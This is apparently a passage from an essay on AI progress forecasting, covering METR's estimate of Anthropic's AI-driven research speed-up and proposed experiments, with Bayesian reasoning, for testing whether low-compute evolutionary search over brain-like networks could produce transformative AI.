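GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but the two reasoning models, o1 and o3, are more capable. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broader capability indices stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers to explain the gap, which is that models may differ in how well they use long outputs.

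The best evidence that AI-run research is speeding up progress comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would be contributing 0.8, or 40% of the new rate. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

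METR argued that a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that a breakthrough couldn't explain why it lasted. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a good answer. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and the faster rate lasted even though coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's speed-up, which began in late 2025, might be the same effect a year later.

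## What observations would count for or against

Kokotajlo and his critics agree on many facts, such as how evolution works and how complicated brains are, so repeating those facts won't settle the dispute. An observation helps only if one side thought it more likely in advance than the other did.

### How far a result should move someone

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a search over roughly brain-like networks would produce transformative AI with Kokotajlo's budget of 10^35 FLOP. A team then uses a much smaller search to produce a simulated worm, and the worm passes a test of its behaviour. By Bayes' rule, your new probability should be

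p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b),

where p is your old probability, a is the chance of a pass if the big search would work, and b is the chance of a pass if it wouldn't. With a at 80% and b at 40%, this gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%.

The inputs here and in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Result | Chance if the big search would work | Chance if it wouldn't | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
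| Larger networks perform better | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| The evolved worm passes | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| The evolved worm fails | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| A search without human knowledge finds a powerful learning method | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| That search finds nothing useful | 70% | 97% | 15% |

Better performance from larger networks wouldn't count for or against the approach, because both sides expect it equally. If an evolutionary search found a powerful learning method without human knowledge, that would count strongly in favour, because sceptics think it very unlikely. Failing to find one in a small search would count against the approach much less, since even supporters expect most small searches to fail.

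Related results shouldn't all count in full. One pass on the worm test would raise the estimate from 20% to 33%, and a second, independent pass would raise it to 50%. But if the second team borrowed the first team's simulator and neuron model, its success was already likely given the first, and the estimate should stay close to 33%.

### Popular evidence that hardly counts

Evolution's success is weak evidence that a search would need little compute, and the brain's complexity is weak evidence against it, though people often cite both. We would see an evolved intelligence however lucky evolution had been, and we would see a complicated brain whether or not a simple design would work.

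Beating a chosen baseline by a point is only slightly more informative. ASI-ARCH's best design did this, but the search started from human papers and a good human design, so someone who expects Neuromorph to fail could easily have predicted the result.

Luck can also produce a gain of this size. If a search tests 1,000 designs that are exactly as good as the baseline, and chance typically moves each score by 0.8 points, the top design will appear to beat the baseline by about 2.6 points. Gideoni and colleagues saw this kind of luck in searches for programs that combine several answers from a language model to solve maths problems. The winning programs' scores fell when they were retested more thoroughly on the same problems. Retraining a winner from scratch, as Xu and colleagues did at larger sizes, removes most of this problem.

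### A worm controller found by search

The most direct small test of Neuromorph is one that Kokotajlo and Shah discussed betting on. The organisers would supply a simulated worm body, the wiring diagram and a budget of 10,000 simulated days. A search would set everything else about the 302 neurons, and nobody could repair a bad design by hand once the search had started. Judges would score the best worm on crawling, escaping damage, approaching food, and learning to avoid a smell that comes with harm. To check that the worm had learned the association, they would also train copies that met the smell and the harm at different times.

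If Kokotajlo is right, most searches should pass, and the worms should also show one or two behaviours that the judges had kept secret. If Shah is right, scores are more likely to stay flat until someone who understands worms intervenes. A worm that crawled but couldn't learn would be hard to interpret, because researchers have already evolved circuits for crawling and steering.

A pass would mean little if something other than the worm's network produced the behavior, as in the earlier experiment that used a worm's wiring to make a fly's body walk. In that experiment, described in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), readings from the body's 148 sensors went into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and all the learning happened in a separate network that controlled the legs.

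The organisers should therefore fix the links between neurons and muscles in advance, and repeat the search with shuffled wiring. If the shuffled worms did just as well, the result would still count in favour of the search, but the wiring diagram would have contributed nothing. A fly's brain is about 500 times larger than a worm's, so repeating the test with a fly would be better evidence about whether the method scales.

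### A search without human papers or modern parts

To test whether a search can find mechanisms that nobody knows yet, we would have to withhold existing knowledge from it, which is difficult when a language model writes the mutations. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) distinguishes what a system can look up, which researchers can control completely, from what its weights already contain, which they can only declare and audit.

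*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. One AI agent spent about ten weeks improving an unusual image classifier. It arrived at several known results without looking them up, such as that deeper networks beat wider ones of the same size, but it had probably seen them in training. When progress stalled, the team gave it access to papers and encouraged it to rewrite the network's code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because the team made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the papers.

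The cleanest test would be an evolutionary search without a language model. The search would start with basic arithmetic and simple spiking units, and would have to produce a learning method that works in deep networks on new tasks.

Another option is a language model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* describes one whose training text all dates from before 1931, over a decade before McCulloch and Pitts described their networks of on–off units. It can solve some simple programming problems after seeing examples, but it is probably much too weak to run a search. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's developers planned a version as capable as GPT-3 for summer 2026. A cutoff of 2016 might be more useful for this dispute, because the training text would explain how to train neural networks but would not describe the transformer.

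*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model forget a known result and then checking whether the model can derive it again. A success would be ambiguous unless researchers could show that the model had forgotten the result.

If a search under these restrictions found a learning method as good as modern ones, that would be very strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view. If it never got beyond shallow networks, while an otherwise identical search with papers did, that would support Byrnes's view that most of the design comes from people's ideas. If both searches failed, the budget may have been too small.

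*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks success on an unsolved problem as the strongest evidence, followed by anticipating a discovery made after the system's cutoff, and then rediscovery. The most convincing outcome would therefore be a learning rule nobody knew before, especially if biologists later found it in animals.

### Search against random sampling at equal cost

One test would measure how much selection contributes. Two teams would use the same source of candidates and the same total computation, including any used for language models and predictors. One team would breed from the best candidates, while the other would draw every candidate independently. The candidates should come from a set of brain-like networks in which most fail, because random sampling already does well among designs people have filtered.

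The teams would also need identical instructions, because if only one method got expert hints, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the hints. Gideoni and colleagues ran the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve three times on a problem about packing circles into a square. With its usual expert hints, it matched the best earlier result every time, but with minimal hints it did so only once.

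A useful way to measure selection's advantage is to count how many random candidates it takes to match the best evolved one. Suppose the best of 1,000 evolved candidates matches the best of 5,000 random ones, and the best of 10,000 evolved candidates matches the best of 500,000 random ones. The advantage would have grown from 5-fold to 50-fold, which is the kind of growth Neuromorph needs. Sceptics should expect the advantage to stay small, or to disappear once people stop choosing the options.

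If the two methods tied because both found good networks, working designs would be common. That would support Kokotajlo's claim that networks "want to work", even though selection added nothing. If both found only gibberish, Shah's prediction would have held at that budget, but a larger search might still succeed.

### Small winners at a hundred times the scale

An affordable search would have to choose its winners while the networks were small. To test whether those winners still beat their baselines when trained with more computation, researchers could register ten or more winners from small searches, then train each winner and its baseline with 100 times as much computation.

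Liu and colleagues have come fairly close with one design, which they chose at 150 million parameters and then trained again at 1.3 billion, using nearly 60 times the computation.

| Test | Small: baseline → winner | Large: baseline → winner |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 → 33.84 | 16.05 → 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% → 43.29% | 52.65% → 54.53% |
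| Finding facts in long texts | 25.79% → 29.76% | 66.86% → 67.29% |

The winner stayed ahead overall, which is encouraging for searches that use little compute. But it lost most of its advantage at finding facts, and went from slightly behind to ahead on common-sense questions. We would need to test many more winners to know how often this happens. If most kept their advantage, small searches would be a useful shortcut. If the average advantage fell to about zero, a low-compute version of Neuromorph would look much less promising, though the full version could still work.

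A new design may beat a small baseline just because it got better settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random combinations therefore gives about a 28% chance of a near-best result with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. The new design and the baseline need equally thorough tuning for a fair comparison.

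Small tests can also undervalue the best designs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Researchers should therefore also train a random sample of the rejected designs at the larger size. If some of those overtook the winners, the small tests would have been a poor guide, even if every winner kept its advantage.

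### Whether the curve flattens

For the last test, researchers would run the same search several times each with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation, and plot the quality of the best design after retesting. The number of designs that pass a fixed standard would be a worse measure, because it can keep growing after the best design has stopped improving.

Even with blind sampling, the best score rises as more designs are tried, so a rising curve isn't enough to support the claim that the search would need little compute. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 random designs will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. If Kokotajlo is right, evolutionary search should produce a clearly steeper curve, because each generation builds on the last. Sceptics should expect the curve to match the one from blind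 sampling or go flat.

The existing curves are too short to decide between these. Liu and colleagues' search found its best design at proposal 68 of 80, but when the AI researchers had no notes on different scientific fields, the last improvement came at proposal 22. Zhao and colleagues found a new best spiking network in five of their ten rounds, the last being the ninth. Neither search trained more than a couple of hundred designs.

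Safdar and Saadeldin's agent produced a much flatter curve. Its first successful change accounted for 79.5% of the total gain on its first task. Later, only 6 of 29 consecutive experiments helped, by an average of 0.17 points. This may reflect the agent's method rather than a limit of search in general, because the agent kept a change only if it immediately improved the current best design. It couldn't accept a step that was worse at first and better later. A flat curve counts strongly against search that uses little compute only if different search methods all stop at about the same level and that level is below the maximum score on the task.

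### Existing forecasts

Forecasters have given probabilities for some related questions, mostly about worms. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) stood at 33% in October 2025, with 115 forecasters. The upload must satisfy top computational neuroscientists, so a simulated worm that behaved competently but resembled no real worm would presumably not count.

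Metaculus' *When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system* is closer to the worm test because it concerns behaviour. In August 2026, its 14 forecasters estimated 2050 as the date when a model will reproduce everything the worm does with at least 90% accuracy. Another question, *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025*, is about whether a model will be able, before 2031, to predict how every neuron responds when one is stimulated. Its 16 forecasters gave that a 25% chance if a proposed research organisation got its funding.

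All three questions require accuracy but don't limit computation. Careful measurement could satisfy them without any search, and a search that used little computation could succeed by Kokotajlo's standard without satisfying any of them. A better question is whether a search limited to 10,000 simulated days can produce a 302-neuron worm that crawls, escapes damage, finds food and learns. The question should count only if some team uses all 10,000 days, because otherwise a "no" might mean that nobody tried.
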